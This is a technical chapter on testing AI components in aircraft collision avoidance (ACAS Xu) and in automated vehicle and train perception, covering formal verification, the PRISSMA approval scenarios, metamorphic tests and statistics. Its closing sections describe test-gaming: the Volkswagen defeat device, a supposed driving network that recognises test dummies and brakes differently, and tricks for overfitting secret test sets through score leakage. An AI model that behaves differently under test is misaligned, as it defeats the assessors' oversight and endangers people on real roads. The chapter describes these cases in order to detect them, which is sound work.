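A later back-to-back comparison was much less favourable, and showed that an average had hidden frequent disagreement about turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 98.5% of the situations in which it advises no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those in which it advises one.

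If, say, 95% of situations are clear, agreement of 98% on those and 60% on the rest averages about 96%. The third sorting question applies here too, because "a situation in the table" is too broad a class when nearly all of them are clear. A tester should report agreement separately for each advisory.

The low figures may exaggerate the networks' errors. The five tables that Boniol and colleagues used contain about 450 million situations in total, while Julian and colleagues describe a table with 120 million, so the networks may have learned from a different version. Julian's single large network preserved 90% to 94% of the turning advisories. Before drawing conclusions from a back-to-back test, testers should confirm that the new version was meant to reproduce the old version it is compared with.

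### What the proofs showed

Back-to-back tests at the table's points don't cover the inputs between those points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to close this gap for the 45 networks with formal verification, which proves a property for all inputs in a region instead of sampling them. They argued that even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not show that such networks were free of faults.

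The Reluplex program uses the fact that each neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons do which, the whole network reduces to linear equations. The program adds a condition that contradicts the desired property, such as "the intruder is directly ahead and the network advises clear of conflict", and searches for an input that satisfies both the condition and the network's equations. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the program can rule out every input, the property holds. It fixes a neuron's state only when it cannot proceed otherwise, so it avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

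Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the networks. They proved, for example, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations with an intruder directly ahead. One check timed out, and some of the others took days. Because the calculations used rounded numbers, the researchers do not claim that the proofs are fully reliable. Such tools have since become a research field of their own. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the organisers used the same ten properties for 186 of the competition's tasks, with a time limit of about two minutes each.

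Two of the failures had different causes, one in the network and the other in the property being tested. The first property required the network to either continue a previous advisory of weak left or report clear of conflict when the vertical separation was large. Reluplex found an input where it did neither. This disagreed with the table and confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation, so the developers planned to retrain the network. The second property required that clear of conflict never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the system is designed to favour continuing its previous advisory.

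Boniol and colleagues later checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. The weak-left property held, which supports the view that the network had been wrong. But four others failed for some previous advisories, including the property that the system should advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Two of the four originally concerned scores, and Boniol and colleagues stored only the final advisory, so their versions of these two are not quite equivalent to the originals. Still, an assessor who had treated the tables as infallible would have missed that they violate properties experts considered desirable.

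Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, whereas a collision results from a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. They worked backwards one second at a time, checking which earlier positions and network decisions could have led to one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

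Within a minute, they found encounters that began at a safe distance and ended in a near collision. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180° to +180°. Both numbers mean straight behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A simple boundary-value test could check whether the advisory is the same for both numbers.

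Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding extreme cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters and found about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million. The aircraft that the networks were guiding never flew faster than about 500 km/h in those near collisions, whereas the backward search found a case at 970 km/h. These results don't show that the networks are worse than the table. Testers would have to run the same encounters with the table to find that out.

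### Hybrid designs

To handle the disagreements, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid that keeps the part of the table that the network gets wrong. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the developers divide the situations into small boxes and use formal verification to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box are consistent with the table. If they cannot confirm this for a box, they store the table's entries for it. In flight, the system checks the stored boxes before it uses the network.

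Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for reduced, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. They ran the networks on every point of the tables and stored every point where the advisory was wrong:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the tables | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
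| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every point by construction. Testing the system on its training data, normally a serious mistake, is legitimate here because the table contains every input the system will ever process and the task is to memorise them all.

It contains every input only because the system first rounds each real situation to the nearest table point. Rounding also makes the equivalence classes valid again, because every situation that rounds to the same point gets the same advisory. One test therefore represents the whole class, although nobody has shown that the advisory is the best one for every situation in it. Damour's boxes don't need rounding, since the proof covers all the values in a box.

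The approach depends on having few inputs. Three variables with 32 to 41 values each give 53,792 points, which a computer can check in moments. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so building a table of exceptions for a pedestrian detector is impractical. Even for ACAS X, Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report are not estimates for the full system, whose horizontal tables would have about 10,000 times as many points.

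Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in binary decision diagrams instead of a network. These are graphs of yes-no questions that merge identical branches. Each 944 MB table shrinks to less than 3 MB, and no advisory changes. The diagrams do not contain the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once. Where that limitation is acceptable, there is little reason to take on the difficulties of testing a network. The diagrams are also faster, taking 7 microseconds on average on a small embedded computer, compared with 514 for a network. The same network software took only 1.6 microseconds on a desktop computer, which shows why timing tests belong on the final hardware.

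### When the old version can be the judge

In the hybrids, the table is the specification, so any departure from it is an error. This makes testing simple but gives up the network's improvements. Julian's network avoided some near collisions because it interpolated better between table points, which a system that rounds to those points and copies the table cannot do.

For most functions, the old version is only an earlier attempt at the same task. Suppose a manufacturer runs both pedestrian detectors on 10,000 images that each contain a pedestrian:

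| | New detector finds the pedestrian | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the pedestrian | 9,000 | 200 |
| Old detector misses | 700 | 100 |

The new detector misses 3% of pedestrians and the old one misses 8%, but they agree on only 91% of the images. A rule that requires 95% agreement would reject the better detector, and a manufacturer could meet the rule by training the new detector to repeat the old one's mistakes.

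The comparison is still useful if people look at the disagreements. They have to judge 900 images instead of 10,000. The 200 pedestrians that only the new detector misses deserve the most attention, because if most of them are children, the lower overall miss rate may not justify the change. The 100 pedestrians that both detectors miss cause no disagreement, so testers can find them only with an independent reference.

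The non-AI version can serve as a test oracle where it defines the correct answer or where independent evidence shows that it is reliable. It may be reliable for only one kind of result. If a radar rarely reports a solid object that isn't there, testers can investigate every case in which the radar reports one and the network reports a clear road, without requiring the two to agree when only the network reports an object.

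### Watching the track: no earlier machine

The obstacle detectors for driverless trains in the previous section replace a person watching the track. The existing tests of the brakes, the train control unit and the messages between them still serve, but there is no earlier test suite for watching the track or earlier program to provide expected results. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, aim for their automated shunting train to drive without dangerous situations, or at least as safely as human drivers.

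Human drivers are hard to use as a test oracle because they leave no record of what they noticed and when, and two drivers will not notice the same object at the same moment. People who label images can provide the correct answers, but they can pause and zoom in, so they set a higher standard than a driver at speed. To compare a detector with drivers, testers would have to show both the same scenes and measure the distance at which each recognises the obstacle. The authority would then have to decide whether the detector should match an average driver or an exceptionally good one.

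Requiring a detector to match a driver is also different from requiring the train to stop in time. A freight train that slows by 0.5 m/s every second needs about 1.1 km to stop from 120 km/h, and on a curve or at night its driver cannot see that far. A detector could therefore be as good as the driver and still not prevent a collision. A test suite that counts only avoided collisions would not count the benefit of braking early enough to make the impact less severe.

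### Conventional checkers in service

Conventional software can sometimes check a network's output in service even if it could not do the task alone. For example, confirming that a marked part of an image shows a signal is easier than finding a signal anywhere in the image. Gruteser and colleagues built such a checker for signals in a shunting yard. The network passes on the part of the image where it has detected a signal, and a small conventional program looks there for the expected shapes and rejects the detection if it cannot find them.

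The checker can remove false detections but cannot detect a signal the network has missed, so the researchers added a safety shield based on a map of the signals. The shield ignores detections where there is no signal, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one. They ran each arrangement 500 times in a simulation that fed the network real images from videos of the track.

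| Arrangement | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6 |
| With checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| With shield | 82.8% | 248 |
| With shield and checker | 63.0% | 217 |
| With shield, and checker for all except stop signals | 80.4% | 247 |

The network alone was perfectly safe because it soon falsely detected a stop signal, and the train stopped and never moved again. The tests have to measure progress as well as safety, because otherwise a parked train would score best.

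Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones. In some runs, a signal changed to stop after the network had correctly recognised it as allowing the train to proceed. The checker rejected the correct detection of the stop signal, so the shield no longer applied and the train ran past the signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the checker, the train was almost as safe as with the shield alone. The remaining difference of 12 runs in 500 could easily be due to chance.

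All these rates are far too low for service, and the researchers attribute them partly to their own imperfect network. But the mechanism applies to any checker that can overrule a detection. In the running example, a radar check that can cancel the camera's braking request would prevent some needless stops but would also cancel a necessary one on some runs. Testers should therefore run the whole suite with the checker on and again with it off, and examine every collision that occurs only when it is on.

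## Adding the tests that a non-AI suite lacks

After an assessor has sorted the old tests, the suite still has few test cases between the old grid points and hardly any at the limits of the learned component. It also lacks tests for inputs without a known correct answer and tests for how the component reacts to something unfamiliar.

The French research project PRISSMA (April 2021 to April 2024) tried to fill such gaps in vehicle approval. The French vehicle-testing company UTAC developed track tests for whole vehicles. Other partners, including the testing laboratory LNE and the research institute Inria, worked on simulation, artificial fog and virtual obstacles.

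### Small variations around a known case

In *Second Controlled Environment Test Campaign as Part of the Global Homologation Process*, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues call a system repeatable and stable if very close inputs give very close results, and chaotic otherwise.

To apply the rule, testers have to set a tolerance, for example that an input change of at most δ changes the result by at most ε. They also have to choose which result to measure, and impact speed is a poor choice. A car that needs 11 m to stop from 50 km/h decelerates at about 8.8 m/s². If it would stop d metres beyond the dummy's line, it crosses the line at √(2 × 8.8 × d) metres per second. An overshoot of 10 cm gives an impact speed of almost 5 km/h, so a tiny change in the input can visibly change the impact speed even if the detector is steady. The moment when braking begins is a fairer measure. Testers still need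 the original pass criterion, because a car that never brakes would pass the stability test.

For the running example, CPFA-50, PRISSMA's list of variations includes:

- a pedestrian who walks at 5 km/h instead of running at 8, or speeds up from 5 to 8 km/h
- a backpack
- a yellow jacket
- a group of waiting pedestrians, of whom one sets off
- a strong light in front of the car
- a different angle for the car's path or the pedestrian's

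A variation should be larger than the protocol's tolerance. Running the dummy at 8.1 km/h instead of 8.0 only repeats the same test.

If testers change one thing at a time, seven variations need eight test cases, the original and one for each change. An orthogonal array also needs eight, but each variation appears in four of them, and every pair of settings appears together in exactly two. Testers can therefore find a detector failure that occurs only when a yellow jacket and a strong light are combined, which they would miss by changing one thing at a time. But each of the seven new cases differs from the original in four ways, so after a failure testers need more runs to find out which changes mattered.

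### A metamorphic test with two jackets

In PRISSMA's yellow-jacket run, the car passes if it avoids the dummy. A metamorphic test compares the car's behaviour when the dummy wears each of the two jackets, so it can also reveal a delay that does not yet cause a collision.

Suppose the dummy first wears a blue jacket and then a yellow one, in daylight, with everything else unchanged. The relation holds if the change of jacket shifts the average start of braking by no more than 0.10 seconds in either direction. At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m in that time, and a delay of that length would use up a third of the 0.30-second time reserve assumed earlier for this car.

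The time at which braking starts also varies between runs with the same jacket. If its standard deviation is 0.10 seconds, the difference between one blue run and one yellow run has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.10, or 0.14 seconds. A car that ignores colour would then exceed the tolerance in 48% of such comparisons. Reducing that to 5% would require a tolerance of 0.28 seconds, almost the whole reserve.

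A better test keeps the tolerance and compares averages. With ten runs per jacket, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.08 seconds to either side of the measured value (1.73 × 0.10 × √(2/10)). The car passes if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10 seconds. A car whose true difference is outside the tolerance then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Runs per jacket | Largest measured difference that passes | Chance that a car unaffected by colour passes |
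|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 s | about 38% |
| 20 | 0.05 s | about 86% |
| 30 | 0.06 s | about 97% |

Twenty runs per jacket is a sensible minimum here. Testers should run the two jackets in random order, so that they don't mistake the effects of warming brakes or a moving sun for an effect of colour. In a simulator, they can give each blue run and its yellow counterpart the same random seeds. Much of the variation then cancels out, so they need fewer runs.

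As with the time reserve, testers have to look at individual runs as well as the average. If the car brakes half a second late in 10% of the yellow runs, the average shifts by only 0.05 seconds, which is within the tolerance.

Testers also have to check that the metamorphic relation is valid. A clearly visible pedestrian should get the same response in any jacket by day, but a black jacket reflects less light at night, so a camera may reasonably detect the pedestrian later. A one-sided relation is more suitable at night, such as requiring that adding reflective strips must not delay braking. A metamorphic test can only supplement the collision test, because a car that brakes too late whatever the pedestrian is wearing still satisfies the relation.

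### Searching for the edge of the ODD

PRISSMA's second track campaign also tried a method for finding a vehicle's limits. Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, in *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, identified the factors that affected each scenario, looked for the limit of each factor and then concentrated the tests there. They argue that if a car's limit is 70 km/h, tests at 60 to 80 km/h are much more useful than tests at 30 km/h.

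The halving method used to find a network's decision boundary works here only if the same input always gives the same result. If results vary, testers can instead use a staircase, raising the speed one step after each clean run and lowering it one step after each failure. The speed then hovers around the value at which the car fails half its runs, which is far too dangerous to serve as the edge of an ODD.

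If testers require two clean runs before each increase, the speed hovers where the pass probability p is about 71% (p² = 0.5). For it to hover where p is 95%, they would need 13 or 14 clean runs before each increase. They can do less testing by finding the approximate edge with a simple staircase and then repeating the test at the manufacturer's declared limit.

Tests just inside the edge of the car's operational design domain (ODD) need different criteria from tests just outside it. Inside, the car has to brake for the pedestrian. Outside, the manufacturer no longer promises that it will, but the car should recognise that it has left its ODD and warn the driver or slow down.

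Some limits, such as fog, are hard to test on an open track. In PRISSMA's fog chamber, 100 pedestrians with different clothes and accessories, from umbrellas to a snowboard, walked the same route in clear air and in two densities of fog. LNE simulated the scene and also filmed the simulation on a screen with a real camera. *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues, reports how version 3 of YOLO, a common object detector, performed on the daytime images. A score of 1 in the next table means the detector found every pedestrian with no false detections.

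| Images | Clear air | Visibility 23 m | Visibility 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Simulation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Simulation filmed by a real camera | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The detector's performance collapses between 23 and 10 m, so a tester could try 16 m next. In the densest fog, it did better on simulated images than on real ones, so a search in simulation alone might place the collapse in denser fog than where it really occurs. The researchers adjusted the simulated fog until it looked acceptable, which may explain part of the difference.

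Each pedestrian walked the route twice in each condition. This design is also useful for metamorphic tests, because the difference between a person's two walks in the same condition indicates how much variation to expect when the clothes stay the same.

### Does uncertainty rise when it should?

Many learned components report a confidence with each result. If the input is unlike anything in the training data, the confidence should fall so that the vehicle can respond cautiously. A test suite written for a program that never reported confidence has no test for this drop.

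To test whether a component reports more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, testers collect sets of images that become steadily less familiar, such as ordinary street scenes, pedestrians with unusual objects, light fog and dense fog. They then pair many familiar images with unfamiliar ones and count how often the component reports higher uncertainty for the unfamiliar image. A component that reports random values would score about 50%, and one that always ranks the unfamiliar image as more uncertain would score 100%.

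Besides ranking cases well, the confidence values must match how often the component is right. If a detector's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in dense fog, but it is right in only 40% of those cases, its confidence has not fallen far enough. Confidence can also fall too far, for example when an unfamiliar yellow jacket is easy to detect. That drop is harmless unless the car reacts by braking hard.

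A detector usually assigns confidence only to the objects it finds, so when it misses a pedestrian, there may be no confidence value to check. Testers therefore need an uncertainty estimate for the whole image, or a separate monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes.

The alarm threshold needs its own test. If a monitor flags 1% of ordinary images and the camera takes 20 images a second, the monitor raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. Requiring several flagged images in a row reduces false alarms, but each extra image delays the response by 50 milliseconds.

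Finally, testers have to check how the vehicle acts when it is uncertain. In February 2024, Inria tested its automated Renault Zoe on a real track while software inserted virtual road users into its laser-scanner data. In one scenario, a fast virtual car approached from behind. When the Zoe tracked that car's speed accurately, it changed lanes and escaped. In other runs it braked, which is usually the cautious response, and the virtual car hit it. Piperno and colleagues suspect that the tracking was poorer in those runs, so the other car's predicted positions spread over so much of the road that the planner found no safe path.

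PRISSMA used "uncertainty testing" in another sense, to mean testing how sensor and positioning errors spread through the system. Its repeatability tests cover this.

### PRISSMA's proposal for approval tests

An early PRISSMA document assumed that AI is not deterministic and that testers can validate it only statistically. The first claim is too broad for a frozen model, but the second is reasonable for perception. However, approval tests have to be cheap. Regnier and colleagues found that most of the measures recommended elsewhere in the project needed thousands of results, while approving a vehicle function usually takes one to ten track tests, or 20 to 50 for the most complex functions.

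They therefore compiled 18 scenarios, from which the approval body would select at most six for a vehicle. A safety audit would first identify the vehicle's weak points and the limits of its ODD. The manufacturer would simulate the most dangerous situations, and the approval body would test the vehicle on a track and then on open roads. In a separate part of the project, PRISSMA tried out open-road tests with two prototype vehicles in Paris.

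| Category | Example | Runs | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Unchanged CPFA-50 | 10 | Not significantly worse than the average car with little or no AI |
| Robustness | Pedestrian in a yellow jacket | 2, plus a third if one fails | The third run must pass |
| Anticipation | Adult standing at the edge of a crossing | 2 | Driver warning, then braking at no more than 5 m/s² |
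| Overfitting | Two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides | 2 | As for repeatability |

The anticipation tests check whether a car avoids the need for an emergency stop. In one, the traffic light is green but an obstruction could hide a pedestrian. In another, a sign shows a lower speed limit that applies only to a motorway exit. In a preliminary drive, the project's Volkswagen Golf misread such a sign and slowed sharply.

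To test for overfitting, UTAC designed situations that the vehicle had in theory never met. In one, a car ahead passes just before a pedestrian steps out. In another, the car ahead swerves at the last moment to reveal a cyclist. In a third, two pedestrians start to cross and one stops before the point of impact. These scenarios are published, so they can lose their value as developers prepare for them. In *Homologation Tests Protocols & Strategy*, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues had already warned that an AI system would learn any catalogue of critical scenarios, and suggested secret, randomized scenarios for the manufacturer's simulator.

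The proposed requirements are weaker than the scenarios. Comparing a car with the average requires measuring that average first, and the project leaves it to authorities and testing organisations to build and update these references. With ten runs, a car can also easily meet the "not significantly worse" requirement. If the average car fails 5% of runs, a car must fail at least three of its ten runs before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. A car that fails 20% of runs, four times the average, would still pass about 68% of the time.

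Under the robustness rule, a car that fails one of two varied runs could pass on a third run that uses another variation, even though it never succeeded with the jacket it missed. The third run should repeat the failed case exactly.

### What the track campaigns found

In 2023 UTAC tested a Golf 8 that adapts its speed to bends and traffic signs, a delivery robot from the supplier Valeo, and a Zoe prototype that the start-up Nexyad had equipped to anticipate risks. The Golf was the only production car, and Regnier and colleagues describe its predictive function as basic, without much AI, so its results provide little evidence about learned components.

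The testers first tried each scenario without measuring equipment. The Golf failed both crossing-pedestrian scenarios, and they dropped these as not relevant for the car. They then selected a scenario it had handled, in which the car approaches a cyclist from behind. According to Régnier and colleagues, the Golf passed all ten runs of this scenario, ten runs with variations of it, and ten with a car parked on the emergency lane. Dropping failed scenarios is sensible when the aim is to find out whether a protocol works, but it means that the thirty successful runs don't show how well the car handles crossing pedestrians.

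Piperno and colleagues conclude from both years of testing that none of the three vehicles was perfectly repeatable or robust. The Golf and the Nexyad Zoe showed useful anticipation, and the Golf and the Valeo robot handled some of the overfitting scenarios.

In April 2024 UTAC tested only the Nexyad Zoe, after Nexyad had improved its perception. In two measured CPFA-50 runs, at 30 and 40 km/h, the car braked early and slowed to about 2 km/h with more than 13 m to spare. It did not react in four runs past two vehicles that had stopped in the neighbouring lane. There was no direct risk of collision, but the researchers thought an average driver might have been ready to brake.

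The robustness tests used a car parked in the emergency lane. Overlap is the share of the Zoe's width in line with the parked car. Raising the risk setting in Nexyad's software makes the Zoe less cautious. A run failed if the Zoe hit the parked car or the test driver had to intervene.

| Speed (km/h) | Overlap | Risk setting | Other change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 50 | Mud on the laser scanner | Fail |
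| 50 | 75% | 50 | None | Pass |
| 60 | 75% | 50 | Parked car at an angle | Fail |
| 40 | 100% | 30 | None | Pass |
| 60 | 100% | 70 | None | Pass |
| 60 | 75% | 30 | None | Fail |
| 60 | 75% | 70 | None | Fail |
| 60 | 75% | 70 | Pedestrian nearby | Pass |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | None | Fail |
| 60 | 50% | 70 | Pedestrian nearby | Pass |

Piperno and colleagues selected these ten runs, all in severe conditions, from a larger number, and put the success rate across all their tests above 90%. Five failures in the ten runs are therefore not an estimate of how often the car fails in service.

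The runs also can't show what caused each failure. Piperno and colleagues point out that the Zoe failed with the parked car at an angle but passed the same type of test with the car straight. That pass was at 50 km/h, however. At 60 km/h and the same overlap, the Zoe also failed both times with the parked car straight and no pedestrian nearby. Nexyad confirmed that angled vehicles are difficult for its system, so the angle may have caused the failure, but these runs do not support that explanation.

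The seventh and eighth runs differ only in whether there is a pedestrian beside the parked car. The pedestrian may have made the obstacle easier to detect. Or the car being tested may pass about half its runs in this situation, and then two single runs would give different results half the time. Ten repeats of each run would have been more informative than ten different combinations.

Inria's tests with its own Zoe did include such repeats. The team kept all settings constant for two days and recorded about 20 runs per scenario. The Zoe collided in half the runs with the fast car from behind and in 30% of those with an oncoming car that was overtaking. It never collided with a car coming from the right at a junction. By PRISSMA's rule, the first scenario looks chaotic, since nearly identical runs ended in either a clear miss or a collision.

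A virtual pedestrian crossing in full view led to a collision in about a quarter of the runs. The report gives the same rate for a virtual pedestrian hidden by a bus, but later describes that rate as higher. When the team replaced the hidden virtual pedestrian with a real dummy, the collision rate was 48% in 21 runs. If the virtual rate was about a quarter, chance would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison in five. The test therefore does not show whether virtual pedestrians are an adequate substitute.

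The team also compared the Zoe's map of its surroundings with a reference map. In the fast-car scenario, the runs that ended in a collision tended to have the more accurate maps. The reference map was rough, but planning, control and positioning errors can also cause collisions, so a good perception score doesn't replace a test of the whole vehicle. Inria's perception software uses Bayesian filtering, a conventional statistical method, rather than a neural network, so PRISSMA's best repeatability data come from a system quite unlike a learned pedestrian detector.

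### How general guidance divides the same work

PRISSMA's categories are specific to driving, but ETSI's test methodology for machine learning (TR 103 910, February 2025) applies to any field. So does the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (November 2025), which explains how to use an existing series of software-testing standards for AI systems. These documents can help an assessor plan and document robustness tests, but they are too general to specify where the dummy should stand or what counts as anticipation. PRISSMA's scenarios supply that detail for cars, and a rail or aviation assessor would have to write their own.

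MLEAP, a research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), separates two properties that PRISSMA's robustness category combines. A model is stable if small disturbances of normal inputs hardly change its output, and robust if it continues to perform under adverse conditions. The distinction is useful because the two properties need different criteria. A slightly faster pedestrian tests stability, and should hardly affect when the car brakes. Mud on the laser scanner tests robustness, and it may be right for the car to respond by slowing down early or handing over to the driver.

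Stability also applies to training, which is stable if retraining the model on slightly different data produces one that behaves much the same. A track test of a single finished car cannot show this. For the trained model, aviation researchers also consider formal methods, which can prove that no disturbance below a certain size changes the output for a given image. A yellow jacket usually falls outside such a proof because it changes many pixels by a large amount, so testers still have to put one on a dummy.

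## Guarding against adaptation to known tests

Developers can train for PRISSMA's published overfitting scenarios, just as they can for CPFA-50. An assessor who uses any published suite therefore has to ask how much of a good result comes from training for those cases.

Adaptation to known tests happens before an assessment, while developers train and compare versions, or afterward, when they prepare the next version. If the model is frozen during the assessment, a laboratory can run the same test 60 times without the model learning from it.

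### How known tests influence a frozen model

Test cases can get into the training data, either directly or as near copies. Video frames taken 50 milliseconds apart are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a good result may only show that the model has memorized the scene. Images taken at the same place on different days cause a milder form of the problem. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that in nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings, about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. The creators of nuScenes intended it for detecting moving objects, so they split the recordings by time, not place. Other researchers later used the same split to test software that maps the road.

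Developers can also adapt a system to a known test without training it on any test case, by training many versions, scoring them all on the same cases and keeping the best. Some of that version's lead is luck, which doesn't carry over to other cases.

Manufacturers usually design for published test protocols openly, and this is often desirable. Consumer tests exist partly to make manufacturers fit better safety systems, and a manufacturer that improves its braking for running adults because Euro NCAP tests it has made the car safer. Designing for a protocol becomes a problem if the system improves only within the conditions tested, for example if engineers choose a camera range that is just enough for the highest test speed.

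If a system continues to learn in service, it can learn from the tests, and the car may brake better for the thirtieth dummy than for the first. The laboratory then has to restore the same saved version before each run. Even if the model is frozen, the car may record its emergency stops and send the recordings to the manufacturer, whose engineers then use them to train the next version. A laboratory that wants to reuse a secret test should disconnect the car from the network and check what the car has stored before returning it.

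### Picking the best of a hundred versions

Suppose developers train 100 versions of a pedestrian detector, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and score them all on the same 200 cases. The scores differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the normal approximation puts the best of the 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, at 95.3%. The exact binomial distribution gives 94.9%. Developers who chose the best version would therefore report a pass rate of about 95%, but it would probably score around 90% on 200 new cases.

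| Versions compared | Average score of the best on 200 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 93.1% |
| 100 | 94.9% |
| 1,000 | 96.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Using more test cases reduces the gain. With 2,000 cases, the best of 100 versions would score about 91.6% on average.

Independent errors are the worst case. Versions of one detector usually share most of their training data, so they tend to fail the same cases. If all 100 failed the same 20 cases, their scores would be equal and selection would have no effect. If the correlation between two versions' errors is 0.75, the gain is about half as large as in the table. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this similarity as one reason why researchers have reused test sets for years with less harm than theory suggests.

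Selection is still worthwhile if some versions are better than others. Suppose the true pass rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The top-scoring version will score more than five points above the average, and about one of those points will reflect a higher true pass rate. The developers were right to choose that version, but they should measure its pass rate on cases that played no part in the choice.

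Developers can adapt a system to test cases even when the cases are secret, because each reported score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning for AI systems, as an example of this gradual leak. By 2024, the competition had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk.

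In an extreme example of this leak, an authority tests whether programs can tell which of 200 secret images contain a pedestrian, and it tells developers only how many answers were right. A developer submits 100 programs that each base their answers on something irrelevant, such as whether the brightness value of one particular pixel is odd. Each program gets about half the images right. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program will get about 71% of the secret images right but only about 50% of any others, even though the developer has never seen the secret images.

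### Recognising the test: the Volkswagen precedent

A system can also detect that a test is under way and behave differently. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to do this. Laboratories measured emissions on rollers, following a fixed sequence of speeds. The software detected the procedure from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

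The software contained no AI. Engineers had written the rule by hand, and it worked so reliably that repeating the tests on the rollers would never have revealed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

Researchers do not appear to have published a case in which a learned driving system recognised an approval test and drove differently because of it, but this could happen without anyone intending it. The dummy in a pedestrian test moves on a flat platform across an otherwise empty track. If many of the emergency stops in the training data come from such tracks, a network may learn to treat the platform as a reason to brake. It would then brake earlier for dummies than for people. Investigators could not find this behaviour by reading the code, as they can with Volkswagen's program, because a network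 has no line of code that detects the test.

Testers can look for this effect with a metamorphic test, running the car first with the platform visible and then with it under a cover that matches the road surface. They compare the average start of braking, as with the two jackets. They can also repeat the run on a closed street with parked cars and shop fronts. The street test is more realistic but less conclusive, because a dummy is harder to see against a busy background.

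### A statistical test for adaptation

Suppose the car passes 190 of 200 known cases and 176 of 200 fresh cases of matched difficulty, with one run per case. The pass rates are 95% and 88%. Over both sets, the car passes 366 of 400 cases, or 91.5%. Without adaptation, the difference between the two rates would have a standard deviation of

√(0.915 × 0.085 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

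The observed drop of 7 points is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a drop at least this large in about 0.6% of such comparisons. This is good evidence that adaptation has occurred, but the estimate of its size is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 12.4 points.

A comparison of known and fresh cases can also miss a smaller effect. If selection has raised a score from 90% to 95%, comparing 200 known cases with 200 fresh ones will detect the increase only about 60% of the time (at a one-sided 5% level). Testers need about 480 cases in each set for a 90% chance of detecting it. Running that many is feasible in simulation or with recorded images, but hardly on a track.

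The comparison can show or rule out adaptation only if the fresh set is matched to the known one in difficulty. A second car whose developers have never seen either set could also pass 190 of the known cases and 176 of the fresh ones, because the fresh set contains more night scenes. The value of z would be the same even though no adaptation had occurred. A fresh set that is easier than the known one can hide adaptation.

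The safest way to match the sets is to draw all 400 cases at random from one pool before development starts, publish half and keep the rest secret. If the known cases have been public for years, testers can instead run both sets on several reference systems whose developers had seen neither. If these systems score an average of 5 points lower on the fresh set, adaptation could account for only about 2 of the 7 points the car lost, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

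### What new image tests found

The best-known study of whether models had adapted to known tests comes from image recognition. Researchers had competed for about ten years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a smaller one with ten categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

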